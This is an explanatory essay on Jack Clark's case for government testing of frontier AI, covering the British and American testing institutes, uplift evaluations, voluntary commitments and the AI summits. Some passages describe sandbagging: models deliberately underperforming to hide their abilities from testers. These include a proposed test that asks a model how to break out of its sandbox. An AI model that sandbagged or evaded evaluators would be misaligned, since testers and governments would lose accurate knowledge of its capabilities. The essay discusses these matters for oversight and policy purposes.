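# Jack Clark on AI safety summits, AI safety institutes and government testing of AI models

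## Who Jack Clark is and how governments began testing AI models

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, and the author of Import AI, a newsletter on AI research. He has argued since before 2023 that governments need to be able to test the most advanced AI systems themselves instead of relying on developers' claims about what those systems can do. Britain and the United States have both set up bodies to do this testing. People still disagree about how well governments can do it, whether the voluntary pledges and international summits that developed around it achieve much, and whether companies should be free to refuse a test.

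Clark began his career as a technology journalist, covering supercomputers and neural networks for publications including The Register and BusinessWeek, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. In August 2016 he left Bloomberg, telling a colleague in a message that "AI is more important than anything else". The colleague read the message aloud a decade later on a podcast, which The Transcript Desk published as *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. Clark became policy director at OpenAI, then helped found Anthropic in 2021 and ran its policy work. On 11 March 2026 Anthropic made him its Head of Public Benefit, leading a new unit to study AI risks, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026).

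The new job took Clark out of day-to-day policy work and brought him closer to model testing. Sarah Heck took over Anthropic's public policy team, and Clark's unit, the Anthropic Institute, took in three existing research teams. One of them, the Frontier Red Team, tests the limits of what the company's models can do. The other two study how people use AI and how it affects jobs and the economy. Anthropic says the Institute can draw on "information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time.

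So Clark knows things about these systems that few outsiders can know. He also has a stake in government testing, because Anthropic is one of the companies whose models are tested. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly examined a new version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Testing rules would cost Anthropic money, though possibly less than they would cost a rival without its own red team, and a good result from a government laboratory helps a company that sells itself on safety. His arguments may still be right despite this interest.

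### What the testers do

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations resemble school exams: a program asks the model a fixed set of questions, compares the answers with a key and calculates a score. These tests are cheap, and other laboratories can repeat them, at least in principle. The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took comments on draft guidance for these automated tests until March 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

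Governments most want to know whether a model would help someone do harm, which an exam score does not measure. Testers therefore measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Suppose officials worry that a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Testing this directly would be irresponsible, so the testers choose a harmless microbe that requires similar laboratory skills. They recruit forty people with no training in biology and randomly assign twenty to use the internet and twenty to use both the internet and the model. Each person writes a plan for the work, and biologists who do not know who had the model mark each plan as workable or not.

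Suppose five people in the first group pass and twelve in the second. The pass rates are 25% and 60%, so the uplift is 35 percentage points. With groups this small, chance could account for much of the gap. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points, which might not concern a minister, to about 64, which would alarm anyone. The comparison group matters as much as the numbers. If the first twenty people had worked without the internet, the measured uplift would have included help they could have got from a search engine. Even a well-run version of this test measures only written plans, and making a working virus takes more than a workable plan.

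Official guidance on such choices is very recent. On 24 November 2026 the American testing body published a first draft of guidance on running uplift tests, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with public comment open until the following February. ("SI" is the US government's new abbreviation for AI, discussed below.) NIST had argued in an earlier document that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model to analyse their results, the kind of rigour the forty-person example needs.

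Some dangerous abilities are easier to test because the model can attempt the task itself. For example, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team used Claude to scan the Firefox browser's code for security flaws, according to SiliconANGLE. The team later tested whether Claude could work out on its own how to exploit the flaws it had found, an ability that an attacker needs but a defender repairing the software does not.

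How much a tester can learn depends on the form of access. With access through an API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program uses another), the tester sends prompts to the model through the developer's service and reads the responses. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, can usually log the prompts, and decides which safety filters are running. The filters can spoil a test, because if the model declines to help with the virus, the tester learns that the refusals held up that day but little about what the model could do for someone who got round them. Developers can give testers a version with the filters off, but the testers then rely on the developer to supply the right version.

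Weight access means running a copy of the model from its weights, the numbers that training produced. A tester who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, look at its internal workings, and keep the test questions secret from the company. But the tester needs a lot of computing power and very good security, since anyone who steals the weights has the model.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so a government can test those models without permission. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026, and NIST lists a later American assessment of it. The model was already public by the time the testers had their results, and nobody can recall a file that people have downloaded.

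In pre-deployment testing, people outside the developer test a model before its release. If they find something alarming, the company can still retrain the model, add safeguards or hold it back. Testing by anyone other than the developer is called third-party testing, and companies and nonprofits do it as well as governments. A government can draw on knowledge that it would not give to a private firm, such as knowledge about biological weapons.

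### The British body

Both governments have renamed their testing bodies more than once, and the names are easy to confuse.

| Date | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) | AI Safety Institute (US AISI) |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute (still UK AISI) | |
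| June 2025 | | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| By October 2026 | | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

The British body began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers announced on 24 April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are large models, trained on huge amounts of data, that people can adapt to many uses. Ministers wanted Britain to have more of this technology and did not set up the taskforce to test it. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* made the new body responsible for "accelerating the UK's capability" in the field. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), a law firm's summary from the same day, described a plan to develop safe and reliable British models to rival ChatGPT, for use in areas such as health care and education.

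Eight weeks later, on 18 June, the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, as the taskforce's chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* now put safety research first among the taskforce's duties, while the funding remained £100 million. Ministers said they had modelled the body on the Vaccine Taskforce, the small team that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and that it would have the same agility and delegated authority. Clark wrote about this version of the taskforce in a 2023 essay.

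The taskforce had been renamed by 12 September 2023, when Hogarth gave evidence to Parliament for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). The transcript lists him as chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce. The new name narrowed the subject from foundation models, many of which are small and fairly harmless, to the few systems whose abilities nobody has had time to study.

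In November 2023, around the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into a lasting institution, the AI Safety Institute. Its stated mission was to keep sudden leaps in AI from catching Britain, or the rest of the world, off guard. The institute was to test advanced models, research AI safety, and share its findings with other governments and the public. It was not a regulator, and it had no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

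The latest change came in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Hogarth, still the chair, said security had been the focus from the start. He had a point, since weapons and hacking had been on the institute's list since 2023. The clearer change was the government's statement that the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech.

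### The American body

The American institute began within days of the British one. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which gave federal agencies long instructions on the safe development and use of AI. That same week his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and standards. NIST does not regulate, so the institute, like the British one, had to rely on companies to cooperate. In its first fourteen months or so, it drafted guidelines for developers, ran joint pre-deployment tests with its British counterpart, and helped host the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in San Francisco.

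President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the institute's future looked uncertain for some months. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft press release that kept the word "safety" in the new name and left the body with largely the same responsibilities. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

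The center's work changed less than the language used to describe it. FedScoop judged at the time that its primary role was more or less the same, and the present mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, mostly supports this. The British institute could agree to nearly all of that mission. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

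Other parts of the mission have no obvious British equivalent. The center also assesses the AI systems of America's adversaries for back doors and foreign influence, and it has published evaluations of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is industry's main government contact for testing, and it represents the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". The same office therefore tests American companies' models and speaks up for those companies overseas, and these roles could conflict if a leading American model did poorly.

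The most recent renaming, which has little to do with testing, came on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The White House announced the order in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and White House officials added that the old term implied mere copying of human thought. The legal definition did not change. Six technology executives, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed an accompanying document.

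That order is presumably why the testing center changed its name. The new name, CAISSI, was in use by 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used it and described the center as part of the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. The article covered a report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official had told the website about coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

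The international network that first met in San Francisco has also dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its ten members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first joint guidance on good practice in evaluation.

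## Why Clark wants governments to test AI themselves

Clark set out his case most fully in July 2023, four months before Britain and the United States founded their institutes. Early that month he published his practical plan in an essay advising the British taskforce. On 18 July he gave most of his reasons in a speech to the UN Security Council, at what Secretary-General António Guterres called the Council's first debate on AI.

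In his speech to the UN Security Council, recorded verbatim in *9381st meeting* (2023), Clark said he expected companies to go on deciding how AI develops because they have the advanced computers, the data and the capital. He gave two reasons why governments should worry about this. The first is that people can misuse the models. A system that helps scientists understand biology may also help someone make a biological weapon. The second is that nobody fully understands the models, which Clark compared to building engines without knowing the science of combustion. Users discover abilities that the developers did not expect, and some faults appear only after release.

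Clark then pointed out that there were not yet any standards, or even best practices, for testing frontier models for misuse, discrimination or safety. This made it hard for governments to write rules that would hold developers to account, and gave companies "an information advantage" in dealing with governments. Clark concluded that any sensible approach to regulation starts with the ability to evaluate a system for a given capability or flaw. He said that approaches that start with "grand policy ideas" and no measurements will fail.

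That conclusion is too broad. A legislature could make developers pay for the harm their models cause without testing any models, although a court would probably want evidence about the model eventually. Clark's argument is stronger for rules about what a model may be able to do. Nobody can enforce a ban on releasing models that help people make weapons unless they have some way to find out which models do.

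In a preface he added to *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, the version of the speech on his own website, Clark wrote that many people in AI policy treat safety as more important than the concentration of power, but that he sees the two as linked. He argued that even if researchers fully solved safety, a world in which a few companies controlled AI might become so unstable "that the fact you solved safety may not mean much". He admitted that some people find this controversial. In the speech itself, he asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of labour that companies can create and sell at the speed of a computer. He said that whoever sells a substitute for human work to the whole world will gain influence over time.

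Government testing would narrow the companies' information advantage, but they would still own the computers, data and capital that Clark's argument began with.

### Why the tester should be a government

Two years before the speech, Clark had explained why governments should test AI themselves rather than leave the work to universities or private auditors, in a paper with Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments continuously measure the abilities and effects of AI systems, much as they already track inflation and road traffic. Outside experts could do some of the work, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the aims and keep the core tools. Officials who run the measurements can direct them at decisions that ministers face. The work also trains public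 servants who can advise other departments, and it makes the government less dependent on third parties.

The paper's best example is facial recognition. In 2018 Gender Shades, an outside audit by academics, found that commercial systems performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types. In 2019 NIST, a government laboratory, evaluated more than a hundred systems from across the industry and found significant differences between demographic groups.

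Without such work, Whittlestone and Clark predicted, companies would deploy harmful technology that governments had no tools to address. Lawmakers would be caught by surprise and pass hurried, ill-informed laws. Industry would also fund measurement schemes built around commercial interests. But they acknowledged that their proposal could fail if a government set up a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government" and its results never informed a decision.

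Clark has wanted governments to see more since then. In 2021 he and Whittlestone stated in a footnote that governments would not seek more information than "a standard customer could expect to get". By September 2022 he was asking the US Senate's commerce committee to support testing through NIST, both before and after deployment, in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2022). He pointed out that outside users, rather than OpenAI, had discovered that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do some basic computer programming. He also wanted publicly funded computing power for academics, since training a frontier model already cost millions of dollars and few universities could afford it.

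Clark presented testing to the senators mainly as good for American industry, comparing it to the safety standards that give people confidence in cars, food and drugs. He mentioned corporate power only in passing, though it was prominent in his UN speech ten months later. His emphasis may have changed in between, or he may have tailored his argument to his audience.

### The plan for the British taskforce

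Clark wrote his essay for the taskforce, *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, while on paternity leave and warned that it might not match Anthropic's institutional views. He sorted possible jobs into four ranks, from P0, without which nothing else would be useful, to P3, which would be nice to have.

The only top-priority (P0) job was being able to send any prompt to any frontier model. Officials could then check what OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind claimed about their models. They could look for dangerous uses of models that anyone can download, and experts could examine a new model before its release. Clark imagined a government telling a company it could release a model only if government experts could first evaluate it for a particular misuse.

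He thought an API, the developer's own channel for sending prompts to a model, would be enough for about 90% of this analysis. He wanted testers to run a model from its weights only when no API existed, as when Meta's LLaMA model leaked, because an API is usually the simplest thing that works. The 90% was a guess, though, and API testing leaves the developer in control of the version under test, which is a problem if testers are meant to check the developer's claims. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) soon had larger plans. In its first progress report, in September, it said that leading companies had promised "deep model access" and that it planned to retrain models and study their inner workings.

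Clark put evaluations at P1 for both misuse and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. For misuse, he wanted the taskforce to favour tests where government has an advantage, such as those that draw on classified information. For alignment, he suggested a test for deception, though he cautioned that the idea might be "wrong/dumb". Testers would ask a model how its sandbox (the closed computing environment in which it runs) works and how someone could break out. They would then look for signs that the model was giving worse answers than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers need other evidence of what the model knows to recognise a deliberately bad answer.

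Four jobs went into P2, each with a reason for not ranking it higher:

- **Tests of effects on society, such as bias.** Clark called this work incredibly important but thought universities, companies and think tanks could do it as well as the taskforce.
- **A better science of evaluation.** This depended on doing the P0 and P1 work first.
- **A review of the field every six months.** Others already wrote such reviews, and Clark thought policy bodies spent too much time "producing paper".
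- **Ideas for regulation.** Good measurements would lead to better rules, but proposing rules is a quick way to make enemies inside a government.

Grants came last, at P3. Clark thought they gave funders an easy feeling of impact and could waste a great deal of money.

Clark's staff list adds up to 15 to 20 people, most of them technical: three engineers to build the software for running models, two to maintain the computers, one to look after the collection of tests, and five to ten researchers and other experts to write new tests. The rest would be a communications professional, two project managers and a full-time leader. Clark worried that officials without technical skills would either get "brainwashed by technical industry actors" or write papers too vague to use. The staff would not need to know how to train a frontier model, which costs far more than running one.

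The essay ends with a warning that governments had, in Clark's view, only a short time to build the staff, skills, equipment and access they needed to judge AI systems for themselves. Otherwise he expected companies to achieve "mass regulatory capture", in which regulators come to serve the companies they are meant to regulate, while those companies built ever more powerful systems. He hoped instead for a "public option" for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. By this he meant that the public, academics and governments should have more say over how companies deploy AI. In American health policy the term usually means government-run insurance offered alongside private plans, but Clark ruled out state-run AI. He called capable government testing the first step towards a public option but did not describe the second.

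Clark co-founded an AI company, which makes it ironic for him to advise a government on how to avoid capture by AI companies. He did at least publish his advice, and he asked people who disagreed to publish rival proposals.

### What Britain built

When Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair in June 2023, the department that housed it employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. By February 2024 the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 23 technical researchers, more people than were on Clark's list. He aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) reported more than 30 that May.

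*Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reports that the institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. Most of what Clark had proposed was under way in some form by then.

| Clark's proposal, July 2023 | Rank | What the British body had reported by November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt any frontier model | P0 | Evaluations of 16 models, with some tests before release |
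| Test for misuse and alignment | P1 | Tests of chemical, biological and cyber misuse, of autonomous behaviour and of safeguards |
| Test for effects on society | P2 | One of its four main areas of testing, under its own research director |
| Improve the science of evaluation | P2 | Inspect, free software for running tests |
| Review the field every six months | P2 | Support staff for an international scientific report, with an interim edition in May 2024 |
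| Develop ideas for regulation | P2 | Evidence for policymakers, but no role in deciding regulation |
| Make grants | P3 | An £8.5 million programme in May 2024 |

Some of the differences are matters of emphasis. The institute took effects on society more seriously than Clark had advised, and it began making grants within a year. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* described a programme, outside the institute's original remit, on how society could withstand the effects of AI. Clark had also recommended renting computing power from public cloud companies because he thought government machines were slow to modernise. According to a summary by the trade association techUK (2024), the institute's second progress report instead highlighted Isambard-AI, a new national supercomputer.

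The most important difference is regulation. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute would not determine regulation or take responsibility for any decision to release a model. This limit may have helped the institute win companies' cooperation, but it also created some risk of the failure that Whittlestone and Clark had described, because the people who measure a danger have no power to act on it.

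It is hard to say how much of this Britain did because of Clark. Ministers had put safety research first among the taskforce's duties before his essay appeared, and the progress reports of September 2023, February 2024 and May 2024 do not mention him.

### How much a test can prove

Clark wrote in the essay that evaluating AI systems is "really, really hard", and compared it to a scene in *The Simpsons* in which a character keeps stepping on rakes that hit him in the face. The software is bad or undocumented, the tests are easy to misuse, and new ones cost a lot to develop. He wrote that in hundreds of conversations, policymakers had assumed, for example, that good tests for fairness already existed or that biological risk was easy to test for. He thought showing them otherwise would be useful in itself.

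Conjecture, a London AI company that favours strict controls on the technology, also published recommendations for the taskforce. It went further, arguing that evaluations cannot certify a model as safe because testers learn only about the abilities their prompts happen to bring out and may miss others.

If a model gives working instructions for something dangerous once in every hundred attempts, testers who try 50 times have about a 60% chance of seeing nothing (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). They would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the instructions even once, and a criminal with a fast computer can make far more attempts than that. These odds also apply only if the testers have thought of the right question. Repeating the wrong prompt will never reveal an ability that appears only with an unusual prompt or an extra software tool.

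The British testers largely agree with Conjecture on this point. Ilott and Leung wrote that their tests are not "government safety certificates". The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* called the science "too nascent" for certification and said the institute had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the full extent of a model's abilities. Testers also have little time. The institute described a system in which experts do slower work only if quick automated tests find something worrying. If the quick tests miss a dangerous ability, the experts may never look for it.

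Models might also hide what they can do, which is called sandbagging. This problem led Clark to suggest a deception test. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and was experimenting with ways to detect sandbagging.

These limits make the condition for release that Clark imagined harder to defend than the rest of his case. A government can use a test to catch a company in a false claim, or to warn of a dangerous ability, even if the test misses a good deal. But a condition for release means someone must eventually decide that a model has passed, and a pass is the result that current tests support least. Conjecture added that testing a finished model comes late, because the developer already has the model and could use it internally, or thieves could steal it. It wanted the taskforce to have the power to stop training runs.

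Governments have other ways to learn what companies are building. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, recommends mandatory reports on AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, along with protection for whistleblowers. It also notes that benchmarks often miss important abilities. An employee who has watched a model for months may know things that a visiting tester would not find in two weeks. But companies write the mandatory reports themselves, so governments still need people who can check them.

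### What Clark told lawmakers in 2024

One critic on an AI safety forum accused Clark of making a different case in Washington. When Senator Cory Booker asked what law he would propose, Clark had said of AI that "the greatest risk is us not using it". The critic concluded that Clark either cared little about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that nobody intended) or was not being open with policymakers.

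The exchange took place in May 2024 at the Hill & Valley Forum, a private gathering of lawmakers and technologists, on a panel that Booker moderated. It was not Senate testimony. According to the transcript in Cognitive Revolution's *Implications of AI on the Global Balance of Power*, Clark wanted government departments to adopt experimental AI aggressively. He also wanted "a testing and measurement regime" to check whether the technology was working, with further regulation if problems persisted. He then made the remark about the greatest risk, tying it to an earlier comment by another panellist, Alex Wang of Scale AI, about the American military's slowness to use AI. Earlier still, Clark had called for tests to keep companies from unknowingly selling something that would help a hostile group do harm.

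Clark still supported testing, and the famous line sounds worse out of context. But the critic had a point. Booker had opened the panel by asking about fears of artificial general intelligence, and Clark never raised misalignment. He said that, apart from the national security tests, the country could mostly rely on existing laws and testing procedures without creating "some entirely new infrastructure". Ten months earlier, he had urged the Security Council to build state capacity. He may have felt that the new American institute had met much of that need, but he did not say so.

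Axios (2024) had quoted Clark that January as saying "we generally want to be quite honest brokers" with information about AI. He told the lawmakers at the forum less about misalignment than he had told the British taskforce, where he had made it a P1 priority.

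## What voluntary pledges and summits can achieve

Governments that cannot demand access to AI models can still ask the companies that make them for promises. Between 2023 and 2025 they did so at the White House and then at a series of international summits. Clark wrote less about these events than one might expect, and when he did, he was often more interested in why governments were in such a weak position.

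### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, three days after Clark spoke to the Security Council, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the main terms. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find how it can fail or do harm. They agreed to look for misuse, risks to society and national security dangers, including biological and cyber threats. They also agreed to work toward sharing information with one another and governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

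The privacy group EPIC described the testing promise as "pre-deployment AI security testing" in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). That sounds much like what Clark had been asking for, but an external tester could be a contractor the company chose and paid. The companies did not promise to let a government run its own tests, or to hold back a model that did badly. The promise on information was even weaker because the companies only had to work toward a goal, which makes the promise hard to break.

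The testing promise also covered fewer models than it seemed to. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the companies had limited it to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". This left out every model already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The word "current" was ambiguous. If it meant July 2023, the promise would soon cover nearly every new model from a leading company. If it meant the day of release, a company whose new model only matched its rivals' would not have to test it. Clark complained that autumn that every AI policy initiative starts with the "soul-draining" job of defining terms, but in this case the definition determined which companies had to test their models.

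In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the center's Paul Scharre called the commitments "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, objected that voluntary safeguards worked out with companies behind closed doors were not enough. Nobody could fine a company simply for breaking a commitment. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, and a lawyer might argue that breaking a public promise is deceptive, but that would be an indirect way to enforce a safety test.

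Events supported Scharre's view for a while. Biden's executive order that October required developers of the largest new models to report their red-team results to the government, until Trump revoked it. But the commitments may have contributed little to the order, because the administration was already preparing it in July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. They probably did more to bring about the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. The companies had promised to set up or join such a body, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum within a week.

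Clark is not known to have commented on the commitments. He did not mention them ten days later in *Import AI 335* (2023), where he wrote at length about Llama 2, a language model that Meta had just released for anyone to download. Clark expected people to do wonderful things with it and perhaps to misuse it in surprising ways. He pointed out that Meta's licence dealt only with "the kinds of actors that follow licenses". He wrote that a company with enough money and skill could change the internet for everyone, "and no one will (or can?) stop you".

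Meta was one of the seven companies at the White House. Clark ranked its Llama 2 model below GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so the testing promise would not have covered Llama 2 even if Meta had released it a month later.

Three weeks after that, in *Import AI 337* (2023), Clark wrote that he was confused and uneasy about parts of AI. He thought safety was a real issue but kept looking for ways to improve it without "profound sacrifices on access or inclusivity". He asked how much permission developers should need before changing society irrevocably, but did not answer. His own influence also bothered him, because he thought most frightening things start with a small group of people deciding how the world should work. Seven companies and the White House might fit that description, though Clark did not apply it to them.

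### Bletchley Park

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. That July, Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 334* that he expected the summit to draw on the new taskforce.

On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and said they would study the risks together and develop their own policies in response. They set no limits on what companies could build. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies, including Anthropic, that governments should have a part in testing new models before and after release. This agreement was not binding either, but it gave governments a role that the White House commitments had not.

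The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had argued for that role in a speech on 26 October, when he complained that AI companies were marking their own homework. Clark argues for government testing on much the same grounds.

Clark covered the speech in *Import AI 346* (2023). He credited Sunak with "constructive pessimism" instead of the usual politician's optimism, because Sunak had warned about chemical and biological weapons and, in the most unlikely and extreme cases, humanity losing control of AI. Clark listed four of Sunak's plans: Britain would build up the taskforce's ability to evaluate models, found a safety institute, seek other countries' support for an expert panel on the state of AI science, and spend almost a billion pounds on a supercomputer for researchers and businesses.

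Clark explicitly judged only one of these plans, the supercomputer. He compared it to the National AI Research Resource, an American proposal for shared computing power, and called it "equally sensible". Oddly, he reported the new testing institute without saying whether he liked it, even though he had spent years asking for government testing. He may have thought his opinion was obvious.

In the same issue he summarised a British government report, partly based on intelligence assessments and published just before the summit. According to the report, generative AI would amplify existing risks over the next 18 months more than it created new ones. Criminals would commit more fraud and cyberattacks, for example, but terrorists planning a physical attack would still have to get hold of materials. This forecast was milder than Sunak's worst cases, and it gave some support to people who thought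 the summit was looking too far ahead. Clark explained the danger by saying that developers are trying to build "everything machines", which by their nature can also do bad things.

Clark turned to the politics in the next issue, *Import AI 347*, while discussing *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper by prominent academics. He mentioned Bletchley only as part of a busy period in AI policy. The academics wanted companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to require audits during training, monitor large computing clusters and let regulators pause a system's development.

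Clark wrote that many of these ideas were sensible, but he found them easier to understand if frontier AI was seen as "hard political power". People who already hold power try to see what a disruptive newcomer is doing, and to neutralise it if it threatens them. In this case, a tiny number of companies had information about the future of AI that nobody else did. Clark blamed governments, which had "chosen not to invest in basic R&D" or in the supercomputers needed for it. He wanted people to spend more time acknowledging "this essential failure".

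Clark's theory fits governments better than it fits the people who wrote the paper, who were mostly university researchers with little power for Anthropic to disrupt. The theory is also convenient for Clark, as a co-founder of one of the newcomers, because it makes demands for oversight look partly like a fight over power. His argument for public investment was stronger, since such investment would have let governments rely less on the companies' word when dealing with them.

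He went on to suggest that AI policy would be simpler if there were "way more actors" building frontier systems. That is doubtful, at least for voluntary agreements, because seven companies can reach one more easily than seventy can. A few weeks later, in *Import AI 352*, Clark described software that ran small language models across four linked phones, and concluded that such methods increased the chance of AI being "functionally ungovernable".

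In the same issue, Clark gave advice on what international talks should produce, drawing on a study of how countries might respond to an asteroid with a 1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2036. The study warned that politicians might play down the risk and put off spending money or changing laws. Clark drew lessons from it for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). He suggested an international working group with links to national institutions that already had the job of preparing. He also wanted demonstrations of possible harms based on present systems, because it is harder to call the asteroid fake if someone can "bring a fragment of it into the present".

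By that standard, Bletchley did fairly well. The new British and American institutes could work together on such demonstrations, and Sunak's expert panel later produced the International AI Safety Report.

Clark also discussed a practical problem for governments that want to share tests. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon is also a useful guide for anyone trying to make a model that can. Paul Bricman, an independent researcher, proposed publishing the questions with hashed answers. A hash is a code that anyone can compute from the right answer but cannot easily reverse. A developer could then check a model's answers without the testers publishing the correct ones. The method works badly if an answer is short enough to guess, so Bricman chose a slow hashing process to make each guess take longer. The questions may also reveal sensitive information.

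At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, explaining what level of risk they would consider intolerable. Meta published its framework a week before the deadline, and some of the others missed it. Even so, outsiders could now see which companies had kept their promise.

### Paris

France held the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. The organisers replaced "safety" in the title with "action", which in practice meant adopting AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. More than 1,500 politicians, business leaders and academics came, and competition between countries for investment shaped much of the discussion, according to MLex's *Paris AI Summit sees shift in focus to growth over safety* (2025). President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion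 of AI investment in France. Jackson's *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (2025) also reported the launch of Current AI, a $400 million initiative to support AI in the public interest.

The Paris summit's final statement, in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, dealt largely with narrowing digital divides and making progress on the UN's development goals. About sixty countries signed it, including China and India, and said they wanted AI to be safe and trustworthy, among other aims. But Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of university slides, found nothing concrete in it about risks, and noted that it didn't even mention the International AI Safety Report. Governments had commissioned that report at Bletchley, and its first full edition had come out less than two weeks earlier.

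The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. American officials had expressed reservations about the text, according to SiliconANGLE's *Paris AI Summit* (2025). In his speech, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety (Stanford HAI, *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape*, 2025) and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, 2025).

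A British government spokesperson gave a different reason from the other government, which disliked the talk of rules. Britain thought the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions of national security. Signing would not have required either government to do anything. But the two countries had the most experienced government testers, so a statement without them was unlikely to do much for testing.

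Anthropic's response was in the words of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, not Clark's. All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on the AI Race* (2025) reported that Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more focus and urgency. He thought governments should have spent more time on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks and on economic disruption.

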